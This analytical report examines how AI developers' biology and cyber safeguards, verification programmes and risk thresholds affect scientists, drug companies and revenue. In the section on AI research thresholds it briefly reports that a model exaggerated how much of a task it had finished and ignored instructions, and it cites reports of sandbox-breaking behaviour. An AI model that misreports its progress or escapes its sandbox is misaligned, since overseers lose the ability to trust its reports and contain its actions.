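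Anthropic's remedy for professionals was the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted users a version of the model with safeguards designed for professional research and development. In June, Anthropic expected some biomedical researchers and companies to get access within weeks, but it did not announce that it had enrolled the first participants until 27 August, eleven weeks after the launch. In between, it suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for a time, and it restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the US government approved.

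Mythos 5.1 followed on 1 September, again only for US organisations at first. IntuitionLabs, which advises drug firms on AI, said the verification programme was invitation-only at that point.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, still has strong biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through an expanded version of the programme. Anthropic has therefore kept the block on the public model through three versions while gradually expanding access for professionals.

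### What a scientist loses when a request goes to a weaker model

Rerouting costs a scientist the difference between two models, and that difference changes with every release.

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions, but this figure is a poor measure of how much the safeguards hinder biological research. It also includes fallbacks for cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model, and most of Fable's users aren't biologists. A laboratory that knows Fable won't do its work has no reason to open a session, so it never appears in the figures.

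Test scores are a better guide. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which measures how well AI agents carry out scientific research, Fable 5 scored 24.7% with its safeguards on and Opus 5 scored 29.0%. The difference is within the margin of error, so there is no sign that researchers who had to use Opus were worse off on this kind of task. Fable 5.1 later scored 52.6% on the same test. If that improvement extended to biology, having to use Opus 5 became a much greater disadvantage in September, even though Anthropic hadn't tightened the filter.

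Opus has since improved too. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, compared with 82.6% for Opus 5.5, so the gap in protein design is still small. But Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the safeguards that ordinary customers get. The verification programme offers more permissive versions of Opus and Sonnet as well as Mythos, which implies that the standard versions also restrict some of the biology that professionals want.

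Losing help with hypotheses may be a bigger loss, because that work depends more on the general model's own reasoning. In June, Anthropic's scientists clearly preferred Mythos 5 for it, although the company was judging its own product.

Even when the weaker model gives a good answer, other scientists may struggle to reproduce an analysis done partly by Fable and partly by Opus. IntuitionLabs advises researchers to record which model they used, when they used it and whether a fallback occurred, and to repeat any important analysis.

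Vetted users face a different problem, because Anthropic by default keeps everything they send to Mythos for 30 days to check for misuse. A drug company may be reluctant to leave data about unpublished molecules on someone else's computers for that long. Anthropic has developed a system that stores this data on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, eligible customers of the cybersecurity programme who already have a zero-retention agreement can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic announced no equivalent exception for life scientists.

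### Why most blocked requests are harmless

When a developer makes a filter stricter, it wrongly blocks more harmless requests and allows fewer dangerous ones. Anthropic's classifiers deliberately block some requests that are very likely harmless because they are close to dangerous ones, which the company calls a safety margin. The original Fable filter had a very large safety margin, and the August update reduced it.

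If attackers are rare, even an accurate filter will block mostly innocent people. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model receives a million biology requests, 100 of them dangerous. The original filter catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. An improved filter catches just as many dangerous requests but wrongly blocks 85% fewer harmless ones.

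| | Total requests | Blocked by the original filter | Blocked by the improved filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 1,500 |
| Dangerous | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless share of blocked requests | | 99% | 94% |

The improved filter is far better for scientists, but about 94% of the requests it blocks are still harmless. Complaints from legitimate users would be common even if a filter worked very well, so they are weak evidence that it is badly made.

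The developer could have achieved the same relief more cheaply by loosening the original filter. Suppose the looser version catches 80 of the 100 dangerous requests, 15 fewer than the original, and lets through about 8,500 more harmless ones. If each wrongful block costs a scientist $20 in lost time, the change saves about $170,000. It is worthwhile only if the extra dangerous requests do less than about $11,000 of harm each, on average. If the harm in question is a $10 trillion catastrophe, each of those requests must have less than roughly a one in 900 million chance of causing it.

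If a wrongful block holds up a drug project and costs $2,000, the break-even chance rises to about one in 9 million. Nobody can estimate the real chance nearly that precisely, so a developer that takes the catastrophe seriously will tend to keep blocking, and a scientist who doubts it will think the filter absurd. Even if both understand the filter's error rates, they disagree about how likely an attack is and how much the model would add to it.

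Anthropic says it made its August filter more precise and checked that the new version would still generally catch harmful and dual-use requests. But it published only the drop in fallbacks, not how many dangerous requests the new filter misses. Outsiders can't tell whether the change helped scientists without reducing safety, as in the table, or made the filter somewhat less safe.

### When the request doesn't reveal the purpose

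More precise filters can help only if something in the request distinguishes a scientist from an attacker. Five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 suggest that some requests contain no such information.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes the five biological cases as potential instances of people using Claude in ways that could support weapons development. In one case, a user wanted help with a grant application for research that would alter a virus. Anthropic accepted that such research could "certainly" lead to better vaccines and treatments, but said it could also make the virus more dangerous (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*).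 The company blocked the request without being able to establish the user's purpose.

Some of the people Anthropic stopped may have been doing legitimate research. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the company didn't name the researchers or institutions involved, which makes its judgement hard to check. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often this difficulty arises. All five cases involved models less capable than Fable and Mythos, and none tested Fable's filter.

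Anthropic concluded that developers will need "account and institutional signals" to verify legitimate users, and will have to keep some data to detect misuse. This supports vetting users, since a user's employer may be more informative than the wording of a question. But Anthropic also linked the cases to "state actors of concern who routinely evade our access controls". State laboratories may pass such checks, even though concern about well-resourced attackers was one of Anthropic's reasons for widening its filter.

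John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objected to leaving such decisions to companies, telling the Associated Press that they have to make value judgements for the whole of society without democratic oversight. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by running its programme with the US government. This gives the decisions more public authority in America, but scientists elsewhere may need a foreign government's approval.

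### GPT-Rosalind and approval in advance

OpenAI instead restricted who could use its model, launching GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for vetted organisations only. It trained the version released in June to answer sophisticated biology questions, and left out the automated monitors that block answers in real time on its more widely available models.

In the earlier example, suppose vetting reduces dangerous requests from 100 in a million to one in a million. The original filter would then wrongly block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop at most one dangerous one. A developer that trusts its vetting has little to gain from such a filter and could spare its customers the interruptions. But if the vetting fails, an attacker inside an approved organisation could get useful answers before anyone noticed.

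OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) lists three conditions for access. An organisation must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have proper oversight and protections against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI also verifies that private applicants are real businesses and screens them for compliance problems. It has a separate route for government bodies that work on public health and biodefence.

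An approved customer must limit access to staff who need it, remove people who no longer do, and guard against misuse by insiders. OpenAI still looks for suspicious activity, using classifiers, patterns in account use and, in some cases, specialist reviewers. It can ask the customer for an explanation, restrict what the customer can do or withdraw access to the model. So a drug company avoids having its questions blocked but takes on paperwork, security work and some scrutiny of its research.

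At first, only business customers in the United States could apply to use GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, almost five months after launch, and its published prices took effect on 5 October. Anthropic charges vetted scientists the same for Mythos 5.2 as for the more restricted Fable 5.2. Both companies price by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word.

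| Model | Who can use it | What happens to a professional biology request | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | It often goes to a less capable model | $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that Anthropic has vetted | The model answers, within safeguards meant for professional research | The same as Fable 5.2 |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations that OpenAI has vetted, in any country | The model answers unless the request is malicious, and OpenAI monitors for misuse | Published rates since 5 October |

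These arrangements largely support the premise for large American drug companies. OpenAI's early customers, such as Amgen and Moderna, have the lawyers and security staff to meet its conditions. If they also wanted Anthropic's best model, they had to wait at least eleven weeks. That delay matters when models improve every few months, but it is short compared with the decade or more that a new drug usually takes.

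### Who vetting leaves out

The burden is heavier for small firms. A company with five employees has to meet the same kinds of security and oversight requirements as one with fifty thousand, and it may have nobody whose job is to meet them. Yet small firms may also depend most on a general model. They are harder to check and have less of a reputation to lose, but neither developer has shown that they are more dangerous.

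OpenAI's arrangements for its mainline models also favour established customers. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers with beneficial projects. The program offers selected institutions a less restricted service that gives more detailed answers on dual-use topics but still blocks help with weapons. Institutions need a service agreement with OpenAI and must request an application through their account representative, which rules out students and independent scientists.

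Anthropic subsidises academic research in biology but has restricted which models biologists can use for it. It offers a discounted plan to heads of laboratories at universities and non-profit institutions, who can add their research staff. It also offers up to $50,000 in credits for individual projects, through a programme that it says has a particular focus on biology and the life sciences. When it expanded this support in August, physicists on the plan could use Fable for research, but biologists were still limited to Opus.

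Researchers in poorer countries probably face the greatest difficulty, though there is little direct evidence. Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September and said it was working with the US government to admit international partners. OpenAI now accepts applications from around the world, but a public health laboratory with unreliable funding may struggle to provide the security OpenAI expects. Such a laboratory may also study local infectious diseases, so much of its work would involve virology, one of the most heavily restricted subjects. The developers' announcements don't include the number or locations of rejected applicants, so the number of researchers affected in poorer countries is unknown.

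Scientists who fail the checks, or never apply, can still use an open model or a less restrictive competitor, as the vaccine researcher who turned to DeepSeek did. As these alternatives improve, the safeguards hinder science less, but attackers can use the alternatives too.

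## What drug discovery is worth to AI developers and to society

A biological limit can cost AI developers, drug companies and patients very different amounts, so each loss needs its own estimate.

### What AI developers earn from biology

Anthropic has published the most about its income, because companies must disclose their finances to sell shares to the American public. It began that process in October with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, uses an amended version of the filing and reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. According to Sacra, Anthropic has no separately disclosed, commercially significant revenue from scientific research. OpenAI doesn't appear to publish a figure for the life sciences either, so outsiders can only estimate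 what the two companies earn from biology.

Usage is a rough guide to what drug discovery is worth to AI developers. Scientific tasks rose from 6% of Claude use at the start of 2025 to just over 7% by August, according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. That figure covers all the sciences, so biology's share was smaller. It is also more than a year old, and it measures how much people used Claude for science, not how much they paid.

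Coding is a much bigger use of AI than drug discovery. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, the company's consumer product, even though some coding had moved to its service for developers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts the company's total revenue at $14 billion a year in the same month. Claude Code alone brought in about 18% of that, and coding as a whole brought in more, because many programmers use Claude through other companies' products.

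Scientists would add little to Anthropic's revenue if they spent only as much as its Enterprise customers who don't write code. Those customers spend less than $75 a month each on average, according to the filing (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A million scientists spending $75 a month each would bring in $900 million a year, about 1% of the $80 billion annual revenue rate that Sacra estimates for October. But a scientist who runs agents for hours at a time could spend many times more than an ordinary office worker.

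OpenAI's customers are also moving beyond programming. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside its original audience of software developers. Some of the new users may be scientists, but this growth doesn't show how many.

Much of what scientists do with these models needs no sensitive biology. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of the Claude sessions and 48.1% of the Claude Code sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). However, the scientists Anthropic surveyed thought coming up with ideas and gathering data mattered more to their results. The most common use of a model may therefore not be the most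 valuable, and help with ideas is closer than data analysis to what the expert threshold describes.

### What drug companies gain

Investors are putting large sums into AI drug discovery. Isomorphic Labs raised $2.1 billion in May from investors including Thrive Capital, Alphabet and the British government's Sovereign AI Fund (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). It will spend the money on its drug design engine and on moving its own drugs towards human trials, alongside its work with larger drug companies. Enveda, which uses AI to look for medicines in plants and microbes, raised $311 million in September (Wu, 2026).

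These sums reflect what investors hope to gain, not what AI has earned for drug companies. They also overstate what a limit on general models would put at risk, because Isomorphic designs molecules with its own specialised system. Other companies are more exposed to such a limit, including Novo Nordisk, which plans to use Claude Science in drug development (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*).

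Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of what a general model can do for drug developers. It describes work with BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group, an investment firm. The results below come from 龙's summary of that account in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*.

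Some of the largest savings were in paperwork. Enveda's manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents, so the company built a system in which Claude checks manufacturing records for problems. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. Human review time fell by 89%, from more than 25 hours to less than three. Staff still have to deal with whatever the software flags (Health Data Management, *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker*, 2026). Claude also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, compared with about three months for people doing similar work.

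Bristol Myers Squibb used Claude to analyse private data, plan clinical studies and estimate their chances of success. One of its executives said a single prompt had produced a full preliminary analysis that would normally take people several days. Pleiades, a company The Column Group is setting up, used Claude to assess 45 possible pairings of a target with a disease.

A precise biological filter should block little, if any, of this work or of the older uses listed in Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences*, such as writing statistical code, summarising papers and helping sales teams. It should also allow some laboratory analysis. The Next Web reports that Claude completed a chemical analysis job in minutes, and the model used, Opus 5, is available to anyone.

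Molecular design is more likely to run into a limit. CAR-T therapy reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack cancer, and Generate Biomedicines is trying to make it work against solid tumours. Six of the company's scientists used Claude to redesign part of the therapy's genetic instructions. One design was about 70% shorter than the standard version, and in laboratory tests the cells made about ten times as many of the receptors that recognise the cancer.

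Divergence Labs wants to treat food allergies by removing IgE, the antibody behind allergic reactions, from immune cells. Claude produced about 35,000 designs in roughly a month, almost without supervision. In early tests, 20 could strip IgE from the cells, and three did it better than the existing standard drug. BigHat tested about 1,010 variants of its molecules over ten weeks, and the best bound to its target more than ten times as strongly as before.

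None of these projects has an obvious connection to weapons, but a limit could still affect them because a filter that covers molecular design in general can't easily exempt allergy research. The evidence for their value is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic chose the partners and published the results, and a molecule that performs well in a dish often fails in people. The gains in paperwork are easier to verify because reviewers can count the errors and the hours.

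Drug companies can gain far more from this work than AI developers earn from it. Sacra lists Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens. If each of Enveda's 1,061 pages contains 1,000 tokens and Claude reads every page ten times, the reading would cost about $42. If a reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, the 22 hours saved are worth $2,200, about 50 times as much.

Saving time can be worth even more if it brings a drug to market sooner. A drug's patent usually runs from its application date, so each month of development shortens the time the company can sell without competition. If a drug will sell $1 billion a year, reaching the market three months earlier adds about $250 million in sales. Writing a regulatory document faster could achieve that only if the document was holding up the drug, but it would require no dangerous biology.

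### Results in patients

The best clinical evidence for an AI-designed drug comes from rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used its own AI software to choose the target and design the molecule. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren et al., 2025) reports an early Phase 2 (Phase 2a) trial that randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug.

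The trial's main purpose was to test safety. On the highest dose, 83% of patients had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. The researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. This rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres among the 17 on placebo.

That is an encouraging result for a disease in which lung capacity normally declines. But the groups were tiny, and the uncertainty ranges overlap: a gain of 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the highest dose, and anything from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6 for placebo. Twelve weeks is also too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer, which would take a larger and longer trial.

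Liver problems were among the most common reasons patients stopped taking the drug, so work on a safer successor would involve the kind of toxicity question that strict filters catch.

The number of AI-designed drugs depends on how much of the work AI has to do for a drug to count. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 75 molecules from AI-focused companies that had entered human trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed Phase 1, 21 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. Four of ten succeeded in Phase 2, which is about normal. AI may have made the molecules safer or easier for the body to absorb without making it much easier to choose a target that affects the disease, but ten drugs are too few to be sure.

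The total will have grown since then, but experience in patients is still limited. When the rentosertib results appeared in mid-2025, no regulator had approved a drug that AI had designed from the start. Later that year, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, said it was "too early to call" whether AI had improved drug development, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s new biology tools aim to expedite the R&D process* (2025). Enveda had three candidates in human testing by September 2026, for immune diseases and obesity.

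These early drugs also provide little evidence of what we would lose by restricting today's general models. Insilico designed rentosertib with specialised software years before Fable existed. Most of the drugs that chatbots and agents helped to design in 2026 have not reached patients yet, so clinical trials can't show what a limit on those models would have prevented.

### How trials limit the benefits of faster discovery

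Dataconomy reports that Kauderer-Abrams has also said AI can't shorten clinical trials, and that its main benefits are in data analysis, comparisons and regulatory paperwork. To learn whether a drug slows a disease over a year, researchers have to treat patients for a year. They must also find enough patients, which would be harder if there were many more new drugs to test.

Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, is more optimistic. He thinks new AI models could cut drug development from 12 years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could raise the success rate from 8% to 16%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs*.

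Faster discovery alone probably couldn't save as much time as Narasimhan forecasts. If the work before human trials takes four of the 12 years, using AI to halve it would get a drug to patients after ten years, and even eliminating it would leave eight. The forecast therefore seems to require shortening the later stages too, perhaps through quicker paperwork, shorter gaps between trials or better choices about which patients to recruit.

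A higher success rate could matter more than speed. If 16% of candidates succeeded instead of 8%, a company that starts with 100 would end up with 16 drugs instead of eight, and would run fewer expensive trials for each success. Narasimhan expects this improvement to come from predicting safety, which involves toxicology, one of the subjects that developers have restricted most. Filters that don't affect paperwork could therefore still interfere with one of AI's greatest benefits for patients.

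Anthropic's own drug programmes show that patients can wait years for a treatment even when the early research goes quickly. Anthropic bought Mithril Medicine, which Cody Tranbarger had run alone, using Claude to help coordinate 11 outside laboratories. In less than 18 months, Mithril took a treatment for a rare childhood muscular dystrophy from an idea to tests in mice, with positive early results. Anthropic expects human trials to begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest. If the treatment then needed the seven or eight years that Amodei considers typical, it would reach patients in about 2036. Anthropic has also built a laboratory for physical experiments (Reuters, *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program*, 2026), so it doesn't expect computer predictions alone to be enough.

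Long trials delay the harm a limit does to patients, but they don't prevent it. A candidate that researchers find a year late will usually reach patients about a year late. Suppose, as an invented example, that each year's new medicines save 100,000 more lives annually than the medicines before them, and that a limit delays all new medicines. Righetti's scenario for AI without new safeguards involved about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year from biological attacks. Even if the limit prevented all of those deaths, a delay of about six weeks would cause as many deaths as the limit prevented.

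If the limit slowed only a tenth of new medicines, the break-even delay would be about 14 months. This figure depends heavily on the invented 100,000, and Righetti's estimate is very uncertain. But the example shows how a limit that hardly affects a developer's revenue could still do more harm than good, and why a precise filter matters to patients.

### A worked estimate of commercial overlap

A developer's commercial exposure to a biological limit is the product of three quantities: the share of its revenue that comes from biology, the share of that work the limit would block, and the share of the blocked work that vetted access fails to restore.

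The table applies this to Anthropic's revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Every percentage in it is an assumption. The highest figure for biology's share of revenue, 7%, is the share of Claude use that went to all the sciences in August 2025. The lowest, 1%, is close to the revenue from a million scientists paying $75 a month each.

| Case | Revenue from biology | Share blocked | Share vetting fails to restore | Remaining overlap | Revenue affected |
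|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise filter, good vetting | 1% | 10% | 20% | 0.02% | $7 million |
| Middle case | 3% | 30% | 50% | 0.45% | $150 million |
| Almost all biology blocked, no vetting | 7% | 90% | 100% | 6.3% | $2.1 billion |

The highest result is more than 300 times the lowest. A developer can influence most of that difference because it chooses how much to block and how quickly to vet customers. If Anthropic switched from the middle case's safeguards to those in the first row, and biology stayed at 3% of its revenue, the affected revenue would fall from $150 million to about $20 million.

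In its accounts, Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. That is four times the middle estimate. The company also estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who broke its rules or commercial terms. Removing all of them would cost it about as much as the table's worst case.

Anthropic would still earn some of this revenue from rerouted requests. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, so if Anthropic charged the Opus price and the answers used the same number of tokens, it would lose about $75 million in the middle case instead of $150 million. Some customers would also pay for Fable or Mythos to do work that the filter doesn't affect.

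The loss could be larger if customers leave. A drug company may prefer to buy all its AI from one developer, and if that developer blocks its chemistry work, the company may take its coding and paperwork elsewhere too. If each dollar of revenue lost from blocked biology work led to the loss of another two dollars from ordinary work, the middle estimate would rise to $450 million.

On present figures, a limit on dangerous biology probably costs a general AI developer well under 1% of its revenue if vetting works reasonably well. A company that sells mainly to biologists could lose much more. The estimate leaves out almost everything that drug companies and patients would lose.

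### Does present revenue understate what is at stake?

Anthropic regards biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good, so critics could object that its 2026 accounts are a poor measure of what a limit would cost. Turner's *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026) reports that the company told investors AI would "profoundly accelerate the rate of progress in biology and medicine" and might cure cancer and Alzheimer's disease. In 2024, Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, as quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease* (2026) describes drug discovery as part of the company's growth plan now that it has sold shares to the public.

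The objection holds if safeguards don't improve. If biology grew to 20% of revenue while the filter and vetting stayed as they are in the middle case, the overlap would rise from 0.45% to 3% of revenue. At Anthropic's October revenue rate of $80 billion a year, that would be $2.4 billion a year. The better filter and vetting in the table's first row would cut that to $320 million.

Biology may not grow so quickly as a share of revenue. Coding and office work are growing too, so biology could become a huge business and remain a small part of the total. Anthropic also had shares to sell when it described its prospects, which gave it an incentive to be optimistic, and its head of life sciences is more cautious than Amodei about how much of drug development AI can speed up.

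In future, Anthropic could earn money from medicines it develops itself, as well as from payments for its models. Its scientists have already used Mythos 5 for drug design. Developing medicines gives Anthropic a possible conflict of interest, because it also decides which other drug companies may use its strongest model. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's programmes are for neglected diseases that other drug companies consider unprofitable, which reduces the conflict for now.

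Those programmes are also an extreme case of health value that revenue doesn't measure. A treatment for a rare childhood disease could transform its patients' lives and earn almost nothing, so a limit that prevented it would barely affect any company's accounts. Anthropic acknowledged the wider problem in its filing, writing that encouraging AI's benefits to others and guarding against its harms is partly "in tension with the natural incentives of a for-profit company".

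## How the cyber and AI research thresholds compare

Anthropic earns far more from software work than from biology, but a limit on hacking could still cost it little if a filter could block attacks without blocking ordinary programming. The fourth premise of the contrast claim is that developers can't separate dangerous uses from ordinary ones in this way for cyberattack or AI research.

### Thresholds for AI research

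Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where rapid progress might upset the global balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because it thinks models are probably strongest there and that faster AI progress could very quickly lead to the other dangers the policy covers.

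A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also crosses the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly explains much of the change. Anthropic compares the new pace with the pace it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest progress it has seen without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. Doubling is a demanding standard because, in Anthropic's example, more computing power and better methods together normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, and twice that pace would produce an 81-fold improvement.

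OpenAI and Google have similar thresholds. The table lists them beside each company's most serious cyber threshold. Its sources include the April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's main policy sets no cyber threshold, so its cyber entry comes from a separate framework that the company wrote to comply with AI laws.

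| Company | AI research | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replace the whole research staff at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Carry out entire operations without human help, including new methods of attack |
| OpenAI | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automated AI research | Critical: build working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal |
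| Google | Acceleration: AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Automation: do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

### What AI developers want for themselves

The AI research thresholds describe a system that any AI company would want to own, whereas the biological thresholds describe help with a weapon, which no lawful customer needs. To judge whether a model could replace its staff, Anthropic relies mainly on its experience of using the model for everyday research, so it assesses the model's danger largely by how useful the model is.

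In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 hadn't crossed the threshold. The model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished and ignored important instructions. But Anthropic was less confident than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests had become too easy for its models and it saw early signs that research might be speeding up. Its measures of acceleration also lag behind events.

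METR, which tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, reached a similar view. The model did particularly well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, where it could measure its own progress. It fell short of experts on open-ended research and on judging arguments. METR thought it would noticeably speed up researchers but probably couldn't run a leading research project reliably for several weeks by itself. An AI company would pay for the judgement it lacked, just as a drug company would pay for the scientific judgement it lacked in biology.

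A model can be very valuable without crossing the threshold. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about the earlier Mythos Preview, they estimated on average that they were about four times as productive as they would have been with no AI. METR suspects this was too high, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress had less than doubled.

Those two figures can both be right. Suppose half the time on a project is spent writing code and analysing results, and the other half waiting for computers to finish experiments. A model that made the coding and analysis four times as fast would cut a 12-month project to seven and a half months. That is 1.6 times the original pace, which is below Anthropic's threshold.

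The thresholds also don't require developers to give up automated research. Google recommends much stronger security for a model that can automate its AI research than for one that crosses its biological or cyber threshold, and accepts that this may slow innovation. Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems. These measures take money and time, but a company that met them could keep the benefits of the model. A rule that kept models below the threshold would be a much greater burden, because developers would lose the ability to automate research.

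Developers can more easily separate dangerous work from ordinary work when they sell AI research help to others. A bank that trains a small model to detect fraud doesn't need to build infrastructure for a frontier model, so Anthropic's narrow limits on Fable mostly don't affect it. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi accepts that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to help others build frontier models, but suspects that competition is one of them. Blocking rivals can protect Anthropic's business as well as the public, so the limits may cost the company very little on net, or even make it money.

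The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for the developers' own research than for their sales to other companies.

### Why finding a flaw is like fixing one

To find a security flaw, a model has to read a program, work out how it will handle input its developers didn't expect, and identify where that behaviour differs from what they intended. A programmer looking for the cause of an ordinary crash does much the same. Once the flaw is found, a defender changes the code to remove it, while an attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to do something unauthorised. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic considered these abilities inherently dual-use.

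General improvements in programming can therefore make a model better at cyberattacks even if nobody trains it for that. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks and that its cybersecurity gains were a by-product of broader improvements. Opus 5 nonetheless found flaws at nearly the same rate as Mythos 5.

Opus 5 was much worse than Mythos 5.1 at exploiting software flaws, though it found them about as often, which suggests that a model can be good at finding flaws without being equally good at exploiting them. In Anthropic's tests on open-source software with all safeguards off, Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 each identified flaws in about 79% or 80% of trials, but Mythos 5.1 reached the highest level of exploitation on 17 targets and Opus 5 on only four. In a separate test, on flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its Firefox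 browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of trials, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5. The test left out some of the browser's normal protections, so these rates would be lower against a real user's browser.

These results weaken the fourth premise. A developer probably can't make a model that is excellent at programming and bad at finding flaws, but it may be able to restrict exploits without restricting much programming.

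### How Anthropic narrowed its cyber filter

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups by whether they would help attackers or defenders more. It prohibits work such as making ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Ordinary debugging, secure programming and repairing known flaws are benign, and the filter should allow them. The two groups in between cover dual-use work. Anthropic tries to block the high-risk group and allow much of the low-risk one.

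The high-risk group includes penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. Whether the work is legitimate depends on the tester's identity and the system owner's permission, and the model may be unable to confirm either. Virologists face the same difficulty when a filter screens their questions without information about their laboratories.

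With Fable 5.1, Anthropic narrowed its restrictions on finding software flaws. It let everyone use the model to search source code, which programmers write, but still blocked searches of compiled programs, which computers run, and the development of exploits. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. The distinction is imperfect because anyone can read open-source code, and some people have good reasons to examine compiled programs. Anthropic accepts some risk because it thinks defenders gain more than attackers when someone finds and responsibly discloses a flaw.

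Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer harmless cyber requests than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic said the safeguards were as strong as before. These percentages count all blocks, so they don't show how many of the blocked requests were harmless.

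The filter still hinders people who aren't doing security work. paddo (2026) points out in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a programming test, although the two are the same model. Anthropic attributed the difference to cyber safeguards that interrupted tasks with no cyber content. Biology filters are less likely to interrupt programmers, because few programming tasks look like virology.

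Security specialists also lose more than biologists when Fable redirects a request, because biology requests go to Opus 5 and cyber requests go to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that the filter intervened in every cyber capability test, so Fable 5.1 performed almost the same on them as Opus 4.8.

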